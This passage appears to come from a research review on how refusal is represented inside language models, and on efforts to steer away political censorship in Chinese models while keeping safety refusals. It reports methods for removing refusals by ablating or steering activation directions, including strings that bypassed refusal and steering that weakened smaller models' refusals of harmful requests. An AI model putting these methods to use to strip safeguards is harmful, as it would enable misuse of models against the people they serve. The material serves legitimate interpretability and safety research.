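Adding either direction to harmless instructions can produce refusals. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction led to refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%, so counting refusals would not distinguish them. The experimenters instead followed each instruction with a question for which harmfulness and refusal call for opposite words. They asked whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a question about how to kill the lights in a room, the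 right answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", as if the model represented the question as harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

"No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction may just make negative replies more likely. This fits the study's interpretation that the direction mainly encodes surface-level signs of refusal. Ablating it would then stop the model from refusing, even though its activations still represent the request as harmful. A refusal with another cause, such as a missing attachment or a political subject, could start from a different representation and still depend on the same later step.

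### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared refusals with different causes. Seven of their eleven categories concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice and harmless requests that look harmful. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat the model as a person. None of the eleven covers political censorship. In each of three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, they derived a direction for each category from 32 prompts that should not receive a straightforward answer and 32 ordinary prompts.

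The refusal directions for different categories of prompts differed considerably. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but it was 0.92 for hate speech and crime, and −0.06 for incomplete requests and harmless requests that look harmful. Different samples of prompts from the same category gave directions with an average similarity of about 0.96 or more, so random sampling of prompts does not explain the differences between categories.

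Topic does not seem to explain them either. Joad and colleagues rewrote the safety prompts as requests on the same subjects that were beyond the model's abilities, and derived a new direction from the rewritten prompts. Steering with it raised the number of refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Four of six such rewritings changed the results in the intended way, and the other two had no effect.

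A cosine similarity of around 0.5 between two refusal directions does not show that the two kinds of refusal have much in common. The experimenters computed ten of the eleven directions by subtracting an average over prompts from the same ordinary pool. If this average and the averages for two refusal categories are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The two directions both start at the ordinary average, so they meet at 60 degrees and their cosine is 0.5. Values such as 0.92 require a closer relation. The study is also consistent with *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, which found that refusal directions were similar across categories of risk. Those categories were all kinds of harm, and Joad and colleagues also found that directions for different kinds of harm were close together.

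The steering test used 200 prompts, 50 from each of four groups: harmful prompts that the model refuses, harmful prompts that it answers, harmless prompts that it refuses, and harmless prompts that it answers. Adding any of the eleven directions strongly made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. We can learn little from this agreement at high strength, because any strong enough push towards refusal makes the model refuse almost everything.

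At lower strengths, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person needed about twice the strength of the crime direction before Gemma refused 66% of the harmless prompts. At that level of over-refusal, Gemma refused 98 to 100% of the harmful prompts with either direction. The trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones was therefore about the same for both directions, although their effects clearly differed at equal strength. Joad and colleagues describe this shared trade-off as a single control knob.

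The directions also affected the reasons the models gave for refusing. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all 25 of Gemma's sampled responses cited the limits of an AI system. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% treated the prompt as unclear, and with a general safety direction, all cited harm or ethics. The pattern was less consistent in Llama 3, where even the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced safety reasons.

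Ablating a single direction derived from safety prompts ended all of Gemma's refusals about crime, hate speech and inappropriate topics in the test, but Gemma still refused 45% of the requests that exceeded its abilities or treated it as a person, and 34% of the incomplete ones. Ablating the direction for any one of the eleven categories stopped at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals across all categories. Ablating a direction derived from a mixture of all eleven stopped 46% on average over five random draws of prompts, and 74% in the best draw.

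Simple geometry could explain why so many directions cause refusals but so few stop them. Suppose that refusal depends on an activation's component along a direction $\hat c$, and that the derived direction $\hat v$ has cosine similarity $\gamma$ with it. Adding $k\hat v$ raises the component by $k\gamma$, so more strength makes up for a poor match. Ablating $\hat v$ leaves the fraction

$$1-\gamma^2$$

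of the component, if the activation contains nothing else along $\hat v$. With a similarity of 0.9 only 19% remains, but with 0.5 it is 75%, and no increase in strength can help. Removal is therefore the more demanding test of a direction.

A direction may also fail to remove refusals because of the prompts used to compute it. Two directions for Gemma came from the same safety dataset, WildGuardMix, with slightly different rules for selecting prompts, but one stopped 75.8% of refusals and the other 1.8%. On Qwen-7B, the direction computed from harmless requests that look harmful stopped most refusals in every category. The poor results of individual category directions on Gemma are therefore only weak evidence that each kind of refusal has its own mechanism.

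### What the eleven directions share

To look for common parts, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \text{with most } z_j = 0.$$

Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. The vector $d_j$ is its direction, and $z_j$ measures how active it is on a given prompt. The dictionaries for Gemma had 16,384 latents per layer. Researchers hope individual latents will be easier to interpret than the whole activation.

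For each category, the experimenters scored latents by how much more often they were active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless ones that it answered. A latent active on 80% of the first group and 10% of the second would score 0.7. They averaged the directions of the ten highest-scoring latents and steered with the result. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts again rose together, while vectors made from random latents had much weaker effects. Combinations of the high-scoring latents came close to the original category directions, with average similarities of 0.85 to 0.97.

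They conclude that all kinds of refusal draw on a common core of latents, and that other latents belong to particular styles or domains, such as legal disclaimers or brief claims not to understand. The direction for each category would then be a sum $v_i = c + s_i$, where $c$ is common to all categories and $s_i$ is specific to one. Adding any $v_i$ adds both $c$, which makes the model refuse, and $s_i$, which influences the reason it gives.

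The size of this core is uncertain because the study lists more latents as shared by all eleven categories than by some pairs of those categories, which is impossible. It is also unclear what the latents represent. GPT-4 labeled each latent based on the prompts that activated it most, and it gave one latent different labels in two datasets, missing attachments in one and requests about malware in the other.

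### Cones of directions

Instead of averaging over prompts, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched directly for directions with two effects. Adding more of the direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals of harmful prompts without changing responses to harmless ones. They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. With perpendicular unit vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$, a cone is the set

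$$\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}$$

without the zero vector. In two dimensions it is the quarter of the plane between $b_1$ and $b_2$. It contains $0.6\,b_1+0.8\,b_2$ but not $0.6\,b_1-0.8\,b_2$, because the negative part could work against refusal.

The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. To check a cone, they drew 256 directions from it and ablated each one separately. As the number of dimensions grew, more of these directions had little effect. This happened more slowly in larger Qwen models, whose activations have more entries (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model).

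All the directions in a cone could still act on a single mechanism, because the $b_i$ are perpendicular but not necessarily independent. When the experimenters ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the activations also became less aligned with the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix the two. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer.

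A search for directions that are independent in this sense still found several that reduced refusals clearly more than random vectors did, though later ones tended to be weaker. Ablating more of them together increased the effect, and on Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more worked better than ablating the ordinary difference in means. Combining differences in means from several layers brought no such gain. These results are fairly good evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism.

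One reason for caution is that a search can find directions that disrupt refusal even if the model doesn't use them in normal operation. To address this, Wollschläger and colleagues constructed input strings that made the activations less aligned with one independent direction. These strings bypassed refusal in 36% of cases, so input can at least affect activations along that direction. A second reason is that they optimised every direction towards the same sample responses, which they had produced with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that this may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

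### Other languages

Most of these experiments used English prompts. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) extends the method by first identifying the words a model typically uses to begin a refusal in each language. According to the summary in *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), refusal directions transferred across 14 languages, but models separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English.

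Their own study covers 18 languages and three models. In languages with a moderate amount of training data, such as Hindi and Turkish, a classifier could still recognise harmful requests from the activations, but the activations often did not extend far enough along the English refusal direction for the model to refuse. In Yoruba and Zulu, harmful requests became hard to recognise in late layers. A model can therefore have one refusal direction for all languages without refusing the same requests in each. For example, GLM-Z1 answered accurately about Tiananmen in English but refused in Chinese. It could have one direction for both languages, with activations that extend far enough along it only in Chinese.

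### Models that reason before they answer

None of the 13 models studied in 2024 was a reasoning model. A reasoning model's chain of thought becomes part of the input for everything that follows, so it can affect whether the model refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that fixing the chain of thought made refusal much more predictable. On some prompts, whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, refused depended on the first sentence of its chain of thought. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, refusal developed more gradually over the chain of thought. A single direction captured refusal less cleanly than in chat models, though ablating it still increased compliance with harmful requests.

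*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) measured how much refusal depends on the chain of thought in the same DeepSeek model. Steering the activations while keeping the original chain of thought turned 39% of refusals into compliance. Steering with the chain of thought removed turned 70%, which suggests that the chain of thought had been reinforcing the refusal. When the model wrote a new chain of thought under steering, the figure was 94%. The new chain of thought alone kept 48% of this effect after steering stopped.

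Yang and colleagues conclude that activations and text jointly encode refusal in such models, which makes the models harder to steer through activations alone. Given the 94% figure, this protection applies only when the chain of thought is already fixed. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can steer it from the first token, which also influences the reasoning. The result comes from one small model, and the contrast with GPT-OSS-20B suggests that models trained on another model's output may not be typical. The result may also matter less for political questions, since some versions of DeepSeek-R1 often skip their reasoning on these.

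### One control, several causes

A small example shows how most of these findings can hold at once. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of its activation's components along two perpendicular directions exceeds 1. For one harmful request, both components are 0.7, so the sum is 1.4 and the model refuses. Ablating either direction reduces the sum to 0.7, so the model answers. For a harmless request, both components are 0, and adding 1.4 along either direction makes the model refuse. Each direction passes both of the 2024 tests, ablation and addition, so passing them does not show that a direction is the only one controlling refusal.

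If a request has two components of 1.2 each, ablating one direction leaves the other component at 1.2. That is still above the threshold, so the model refuses until both are ablated. This matches the gain from ablating several independent directions together. It could also explain Llama 2's results, if the system prompt strengthens a part of the refusal signal that ablation does not remove.

The findings show that no single direction controls every refusal. Llama 2 still refused many requests after the edit when its system prompt was present, and Gemma still refused incomplete requests after a safety direction was removed. The findings do support the narrower claim that, in the chat models of 2024, one well-chosen direction was enough to control most refusals of harmful requests without a strong system prompt.

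Researchers disagree about how many separate mechanisms control refusal. Joad and colleagues attribute the common effect of their directions to a core of shared latents, while Wollschläger and colleagues argue for several independent mechanisms. One test would be to remove the shared latents from a model and then add each of the independent directions. If a single core were responsible for all refusals, these directions should no longer have an effect.

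## Can refusals about censored history be removed while safety refusals stay?

Steering removed most of one large model's political refusals without weakening its safety refusals, but the same method weakened safety refusals in two smaller models. Different kinds of refusal can plausibly be separated to some extent, since Gemma still refused many incomplete requests after losing its refusals about crime. Removal is harder to measure for censored history because models often avoid a question without refusing it.

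### How models avoid censored subjects

A generally cautious model may avoid every question about a massacre, so measuring censorship requires a comparison. Frank paired 32 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party with questions of the same form about other countries. Tiananmen was matched with the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University, and Xinjiang with the internment of Japanese Americans. Of 46 models, 38 gave usable data. Baidu's ERNIE and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B censored the Chinese subjects 74 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The gap was 38 points for Amazon's Nova and 21 for a model from the Chinese company Meituan. It was within 10 points in either direction for 29 models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, which is Chinese, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An earlier round with only eight questions had found a gap of 88 points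 for Kimi K2, so results from a handful of prompts are not very reliable.

*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* found refusal rates of 10 to 60% and more censorship in Chinese, according to Frank's summary. Refusing is only one of the ways models respond to sensitive questions. Frank asked four small models such questions in Chinese, and readers categorized the responses. The table gives the percentage of responses in each category. A response can be in more than one category.

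| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasion | Refusal | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 94 | 12 | 0 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 0 | 78 | 41 | 0 | 34 |
| GLM-4-9B | 88 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 34 | 9 | 59 | 0 | 19 |

An audit that counted only refusals would rank GLM-4 as the most censored of the four models, although it was by far the most accurate. Evasion alone is also weak evidence of censorship, because a small model may be vague when it knows little about a subject or handles Chinese poorly. More than half of Phi-4-mini's responses were evasive, although its developer, Microsoft, has no evident reason to protect the Chinese government.

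Alibaba's models seem to have moved from refusing to answering in an approved way. On 16 pointed questions in Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024) refused 6%, Qwen3-8B (April 2025) refused 25%, and two Qwen3.5 models (February 2026) refused none. Google's Gemini scored the answers from 1 for neutral to 5 for pure propaganda, and the average rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to 5. Gemini is a harsh judge, and a human reader agreed with only 14 of the 43 "evasive" labels it gave in a separate set of 96 responses. But it scored the same models at about 1 on the counterpart questions, so general harshness cannot explain the high scores. The drop to zero refusals is less certain, because Gemini also labelled two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers, both short scripts, as refusals. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar shift in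 models that process images as well as text.

Casademunt and colleagues report that Qwen3 models go beyond favourable framing and often state falsehoods about Tiananmen and about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. For *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026), China Media Project made a model write out its reasoning, which contained a list of instructions that included focusing on China's achievements and avoiding any critical statement. This is consistent with the model having been trained to present China favourably, although a written chain of thought doesn't reliably show what caused the answer.

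Omissions are the hardest to detect, because every sentence in the response may be true. *Refusal Steering* cites two 2025 studies on this. Qiu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's model suppressed references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation. Noels and colleagues found that all the major models they examined refused to answer or left out key facts on politically sensitive topics, so the problem extends beyond Chinese developers.

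### Telling censorship from safety refusal

Cyberey and Evans point out that safety training and censorship have the same objective of preventing outputs the developer doesn't want. Whether a restriction counts as safety or censorship depends on the observer's values, but experiments can still show what triggers a refusal.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as drafting a statement or organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented country, which differed only in the two city names and the word for the government. Chinese-developed models refused the China version substantially more often. Generic caution about petitions should not depend on whether the petition is in Shanghai or Atlanta, so this is good evidence of a political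 restriction.

The Chinese-developed models refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. Political scientists have found a similar pattern in Chinese internet censorship, which tolerates a good deal of criticism but suppresses posts that could mobilise people. The models also refused some requests for criticism that involved no mobilisation, though they could tell criticism from mobilisation when asked to classify them.

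Comparisons between countries are less conclusive. Liu and colleagues compared four American and four Chinese models on 58 political requests and 58 other harmful requests of similar severity. The Chinese models' refusal rate exceeded the American models' by 18.4 points more on the political requests than on the others. But 24% of the possible ways to split the eight models into two groups gave a difference at least as large, and the difference fell to −0.9 points without the two most permissive American models. The experiment with place names avoids this problem because it compares each model with itself. However, it uses requests for help with political action, and a developer could have reasons to refuse those that would not apply to a question about 1989.

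Frank also found that the Chinese models that refused did so even for neutral questions, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only provocative ones, such as a prompt that called Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator. This suggests that the subject triggers refusals in those Chinese models, while the tone triggers them in Phi-4.

Frank also compared the models' internal directions for politically sensitive and harmful content. The first came from 24 politically sensitive prompts and their controls, and the second from 120 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In four of five models, the two directions were nearly perpendicular at every layer tested. In the fifth, GLM-4, their cosine similarity was 0.93 in early layers, but it fell to 0.16 with a broader set of political prompts. The estimates depend heavily on the number of prompts. For Yi-1.5-9B, the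 cosine similarity was 0.83 with eight harmful and harmless pairs and 0.06 with 120.

These directions mainly represent what a prompt is about. Two subjects can have perpendicular directions and still lead to refusal through the same later step. Frank reports that removing the safety direction from Qwen3-8B also ended political censorship, which would point to such a shared step. But of the 48 responses after the removal, 35% were still refusals and 23% were evasions, so the result is less clear-cut than that.

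### Refusing without thinking

Cyberey and Evans first derived a refusal–compliance vector from harmful and harmless instructions. Steering eight chat models away from refusal along this vector lowered their average refusal probabilities on JailbreakBench from 0.66–0.97 to 0.02–0.16. The vector removes safety refusals, as expected from its contrast set. Their study of reasoning models is more useful for finding a separate political mechanism.

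Cyberey and Evans tested three models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5 models on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The prompts included 513 harmful requests and 1,455 questions likely to offend the Chinese Communist Party. For each type of prompt, the table shows the percentage that the models refused and the percentage for which they skipped their reasoning, which the researchers call thought suppression.

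| Model | Prompts | Refused | Skipped reasoning | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Harmful | 6.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5B | Political | 25.0 | 59.8 | 24.8 |
| 7B | Harmful | 23.0 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| 7B | Political | 32.4 | 75.3 | 31.5 |
| 32B | Harmful | 25.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 32B | Political | 43.6 | 74.8 | 41.6 |

These figures imply that 95 to 99% of the political refusals came without reasoning, compared with 10 to 19% of the refusals of harmful requests. In one refusal of a harmful request, the chain of thought cited guidelines that the request might violate. Political refusals seem to work differently from safety refusals, at least in these models. The percentages are less informative about ordinary use, because one of the two political datasets contains only questions that an earlier Qwen model had refused.

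In another 33 to 44% of the political cases, the model skipped its reasoning but used no refusal phrase. Many of these answers followed the Chinese government's position. According to Cyberey and Evans, the open refusals often concerned controversial historical events or criticism of leaders, while the answers without reasoning tended to concern questions of China's sovereignty, such as Taiwan's status.

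Cyberey and Evans also steered the 7-billion-parameter model against their vector for thought suppression. The model became more likely to start reasoning, and in a sample response it listed reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China, including government censorship. The evidence that steering restores such answers is mainly examples. Cyberey and Evans measured whether the model began to reason, so it is still unknown whether it would refuse harmful requests after steering. On average, harmful prompts lay further along this vector than harmless ones, though not as far as political ones, so steering probably has some effect on safety refusals.

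In the Taiwan example, the model's position changed with the strength of the steering. Unsteered, it upheld the position that Taiwan is part of China. With moderate steering it described the issue as complex, and with stronger steering it called Taiwan an independent nation. An answer about whether soldiers fired on protesters can be checked against the record, but Taiwan's status is contested, so there is no similar way to determine how much steering would be neutral.

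### Steering an 80-billion-parameter model

*Refusal Steering* aimed to remove political refusals and keep the others. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, who wrote it, work at Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company that sells compressed language models under the name CompactifAI. The company stands to gain if it can show customers outside China that Chinese open-weight models are safe and uncensored.

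The main experiments used Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model. The experimenters derived directions from the set of 579 political and 562 general prompts about China, and from the extended set of 1,497 political prompts and 3,712 others. The study's judge model counted refusals, again in the broad sense, on 340 new political prompts and on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The table shows the percentage refused (first two rows) and test scores (remaining rows) before and after steering with the best method, the weighted ridge estimator on the extended set.

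| Test | 80B reasoning model | 4B reasoning model | 4B chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political prompts | 92.4 → 23.8 | 81.5 → 34.7 | 89.1 → 32.7 |
| JailbreakBench | 99 → 99 | 98 → 78 | 99 → 55 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.7 → 96.1 | 95.0 → 95.1 | 93.4 → 93.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 95.7 → 93.9 | 87.2 → 86.6 | 73.8 → 73.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 88.5 → 88.5 | 85.8 → 88.0 | 83.9 → 83.4 |
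| Engineering (MMLU-Pro) | 76.9 → 67.7 | 66.8 → 66.2 | 61.6 → 61.2 |
| Health (MMLU-Pro) | 75.1 → 75.3 | 67.1 → 67.5 | 67.2 → 66.1 |
| Philosophy (MMLU-Pro) | 73.0 → 69.5 | 55.3 → 57.1 | 58.7 → 59.3 |

In the large model, steering removed about three quarters of the political refusals, and the test detected no loss of safety refusals. The model's engineering score fell by nine points, which the study doesn't explain. The smaller models kept their general abilities but lost many of their safety refusals. After steering, the chat model refused only 55 of the 100 harmful requests.

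Even for the large model, only one of the eight combinations of estimator and contrast set achieved this separation. With the other seven, the model refused between 81 and 92% of harmful requests, down from 99%. Most of these seven showed a trade-off, where removing more political refusals also removed more safety refusals. For example, the plain difference in means on the smaller contrast set cut political refusals to 33% but also cut safety refusals to 81%. The automatic procedure that set the steering strength did not use JailbreakBench, so nobody tuned the successful combination directly for safety. But the result comes from one of eight combinations and only 100 test prompts, so it needs replication on other models and other harmful requests.

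The political direction came from questions about China, but it apparently represents a reluctance to discuss politics in general. When the experimenters reversed the steering to induce refusals, the large model refused more questions about politics elsewhere, including one about whether Britain's National Health Service is collapsing. Its refusal rate on world politics rose from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on general prompts, and to 72% with a modest effect on them. Pushing the rate towards 100% made the model refuse most general prompts too.

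### Where harmful requests belong in the contrast set

One way to protect safety refusals is to include harmful prompts when deriving the direction, but whether this works depends on which group includes them. Suppose an activation has three numbers, for political content, harmful content and refusal. Refused political prompts have the activation (4, 0, 3), refused harmful prompts have (0, 4, 3), and ordinary prompts that the model answers have (0, 0, 0).

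Without harmful requests, the difference in means is (4, 0, 3). Both kinds of refusal share the third number, the refusal number, so ablating this direction also weakens safety refusals. If harmful requests make up half of the refused group, the difference becomes (2, 2, 3) and represents refusal of either kind. If they instead make up half of the comparison group, that group's mean is (0, 2, 1.5) and the difference is (4, −2, 1.5), which contains half as much of the shared refusal signal. The table shows how much of the initial refusal number of 3 remains after ablation.

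| Harmful requests in the contrast set | Political prompt | Harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.92 |
| Half of the refused group | 0 | 0 |
| Half of the comparison group | 1.62 | 3.24 |

Harmful requests therefore help only in the comparison group, even though the model refuses them. The contrast is then between political refusals and everything else, rather than between refusals and answers. The resulting direction contains less of the signal that political and safety refusals share, so it also removes less of the political refusal.

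*Refusal Steering* merged its extended set with the harmful requests that Cyberey and Evans had used. It reports 5,209 prompts in total, but 1,497 and 3,712 already add up to that number, so it is unclear how many harmful requests the set contains and which group they joined. Sorting them by refusal score would put most of them in the refused group, where they should make the result worse. The study attributes its best result to the size of the model and to the variety of the answered prompts, which gives the weighted estimators a better neutral point.

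### Removing over-refusal, and steering only some prompts

Researchers face a similar problem with over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it looks harmful. They want to remove these mistaken refusals and keep the justified ones. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones, Cyberey and Evans found average refusal probabilities before steering of 0.39 for Gemma-2B and 0.32 for Llama-2-7B, but only 0.04 for the newer Qwen2.5-7B.

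Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, aim to remove only mistaken refusals by ablating a single vector. They derive one direction from harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses and another, the ordinary refusal direction, from harmful prompts. They then subtract from the first its component along the second. Suppose the ordinary refusal direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the mistaken-refusal direction is (3, 5, 4). The component is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (3, 0, 4) leaves (0, 5, 0). Ablating this vector does not change the activation's component along the ordinary refusal direction where the ablation is applied. They report fewer mistaken refusals, with the models largely keeping their safety and general abilities.

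The method fails if mistaken and justified refusals have the same direction, because the subtraction then leaves nothing. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that later layers can mix perpendicular directions, so directions that are perpendicular at one layer are not necessarily independent. Frank applied a related correction to political censorship, removing from the political direction any components associated with safety, mathematics, coding, reasoning and writing. In the DeepSeek model, where Frank recorded both versions, the corrected and uncorrected directions gave identical refusal rates. The correction evidently had little to remove, which is consistent with the nearly perpendicular directions in that model.

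A different approach leaves the vector alone and restricts when it applies. In conditional activation steering, which Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, the intervention takes effect only if the activations for a prompt match a chosen pattern. With $s$ for the change that steering makes, $\hat c$ for a direction that represents the condition and $\theta$ for a threshold, a simple version is

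$$x' = \begin{cases} x+s & \text{if } \hat c\cdot x_{\text{prompt}}>\theta,\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a condition limited steering to questions about censored history, the model would process a request for help with fraud as usual. Even a steering vector that removed every kind of refusal would then do little damage. *Refusal Steering* suggests such a condition for inducing political refusals, because its own vector began to affect general prompts at higher strengths.

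The gate then determines how selective the method is. Frank's classifiers recognised political sensitivity well, even on subjects left out of their training, but they only had to separate sensitive questions from harmless counterparts. A gate would also have to exclude harmful requests that mention a censored subject, such as a request for help with violence that cites the events of 1989 as its reason. Otherwise, such a request could satisfy the gate's condition and lose its safety refusal along with its political one.

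### Where selectivity fails

The smaller models in *Refusal Steering* lost safety refusals, and the study suggests that they represent all kinds of refusal in similar ways, while larger models have room to keep them apart. Frank's finding of nearly perpendicular directions in models of 4 to 9 billion parameters does not necessarily contradict this, because Frank compared political and harmful subjects, not the refusals that follow from them. A small model could distinguish the subjects and still use one mechanism to refuse both. Size is a plausible explanation for the lost safety refusals, but nobody has isolated its effect. *Refusal Steering* compared only three models, and the large one differs from the others in architecture as well as size.

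Removing a political direction can also damage the answer. In Qwen3-8B, ablating Frank's political direction ended the refusals, but the model substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen and Waterloo for the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao Zedong's brief invitation to criticise the party in the 1950s. Frank says that 72% of the responses had a wrong event or date. In the detailed count, 39% had wrong events and 20% had wrong dates, which comes close to 72% only if the 14% that lost the topic altogether are included. Just 1% were accurate. The direction seems to have carried information about which event the question was about. Some of these responses came from very strong interventions, which also produced gibberish, so a gentler one might do less harm.

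Frank reports that three other models answered accurately after the same treatment, but they had little censorship to remove on these English questions. Among 32 responses, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. This shows that ablation left those models' factual answers largely intact, but it is weak evidence that ablation recovered suppressed answers.

A direction may also be too narrow or too broad. One that Frank derived from Tiananmen questions alone removed nearly all refusals on that subject in Qwen3-8B, but one derived from eight censored subjects lowered refusals across them only from 23.6% to about 18%. Random directions and directions for sentiment and formality had small, inconsistent effects, so the political content matters. Still, a single political direction may not cover Tibet, Xinjiang and Tiananmen equally well, and separate directions would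 each need enough prompts for a stable estimate.

Finally, some requests do not clearly belong to either group. *Refusal Steering* gives 30 to 40% as a reasonable target for the refusal rate on its political test, because some of the prompts could incite insurrection or encourage acts with severe legal consequences. The best method lowered the rate to 23.8%, so if the estimate is right, the steered model answered some prompts that the experimenters thought it could properly refuse. JailbreakBench would not detect this loss because its harmful requests are of other kinds, such as fraud.

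## Why might well-documented history be easier to recover?

Researchers usually apply the same steering vector to every question in a test, so the vector cannot supply the date of one massacre and the death toll of another. A steered model's statements about either event come from its training. If the model learned more about one event, steering will seem to work better on that event, even if it removes refusals equally well on both.

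### One vector, two subjects

Suppose a model refuses 95% of the questions on each of two historical subjects, and steering lowers both rates to 5%. When the model does answer, it is right 90% of the time about the first subject and 20% of the time about the second. With $r$ for the refusal rate and $k$ for the share of questions whose answers the model knows, the share of correct answers is

$$c=(1-r)\,k,$$

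as long as the model is equally likely to refuse whether or not it knows the answer. The table gives percentages of all questions before and after steering.

| | Well-documented subject | Obscure subject |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 95 → 5 | 95 → 5 |
| Answered correctly | 4.5 → 85.5 | 1 → 19 |
| Answered wrongly | 0.5 → 9.5 | 4 → 76 |

Correct answers rise by 81 percentage points on the first subject and by 18 on the second, although the vector worked equally well on both. Dividing $c$ by $k$ removes the difference, because the steered model gives 95% of the correct answers it can give on each subject. On the obscure subject, steering mainly turned refusals into errors.

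The two subjects in this example differ only in the information the model contains about them. That probably depends on corpus coverage, meaning how often, in what languages and from what sources a subject appears in the pretraining corpus. Coverage could also affect how the model represents a fact, how good a contrast set researchers can build, and how easily they can confirm that an answer is right.

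### How often a model meets a fact

There is strong evidence that models better learn facts that appear often in their training data. As Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) recount in *Predictable Confabulations*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that a model's accuracy on a question rose with the number of training documents that mention its subject. Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that models' memory was reliable only for popular subjects.

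Smith and colleagues measured how recall depends on coverage and model size together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex index, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Software checked each reference against bibliographic databases, and a language model judged its relevance. For 16 models from four families, the resulting score between 0 and 1 roughly followed

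$$\text{quality}=\sigma\big(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of works on the topic. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives about 0.26 for climate change and 0.04 for rural dropout. For one with 405 billion, it gives 0.81 and 0.35. Size has the larger effect per factor of ten. A tenfold increase in parameters improves the score as much as a 1,600-fold increase in coverage.

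The formula explains about 60% of the variation, and the study is correlational. Smith and colleagues could not inspect the training data, so they used the number of works on a topic as a stand-in for how often the topic appears there. Their analysis of citations is a useful check because it compares papers on the same topics. Among the references that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion one. The smaller model recalled mostly famous papers, and the larger one also recalled less famous ones.

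Coverage may matter less for the largest models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had the highest score in the study, and its scores across the 24 topics had almost no correlation with coverage. It still scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural dropout. If historical facts follow the same pattern as references, such a model should correctly reproduce most events that appear in general histories but could still fail on a local one.

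How often a fact appears in pretraining does not fully determine whether a model learns it. *LMEnt* (2025) followed facts through pretraining and found that a model forgot some that appeared more than 1,000 times and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer. Accuracy also depends on which name the question uses. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models about the same fact under different names for its subject. One model correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" for Jack Back, Guetta's pseudonym. The models handled spelling variants well but were less consistent with alternative names and abbreviations. Accuracy rose with the frequency of the name in the question, and often also with the combined frequency of all the subject's names.

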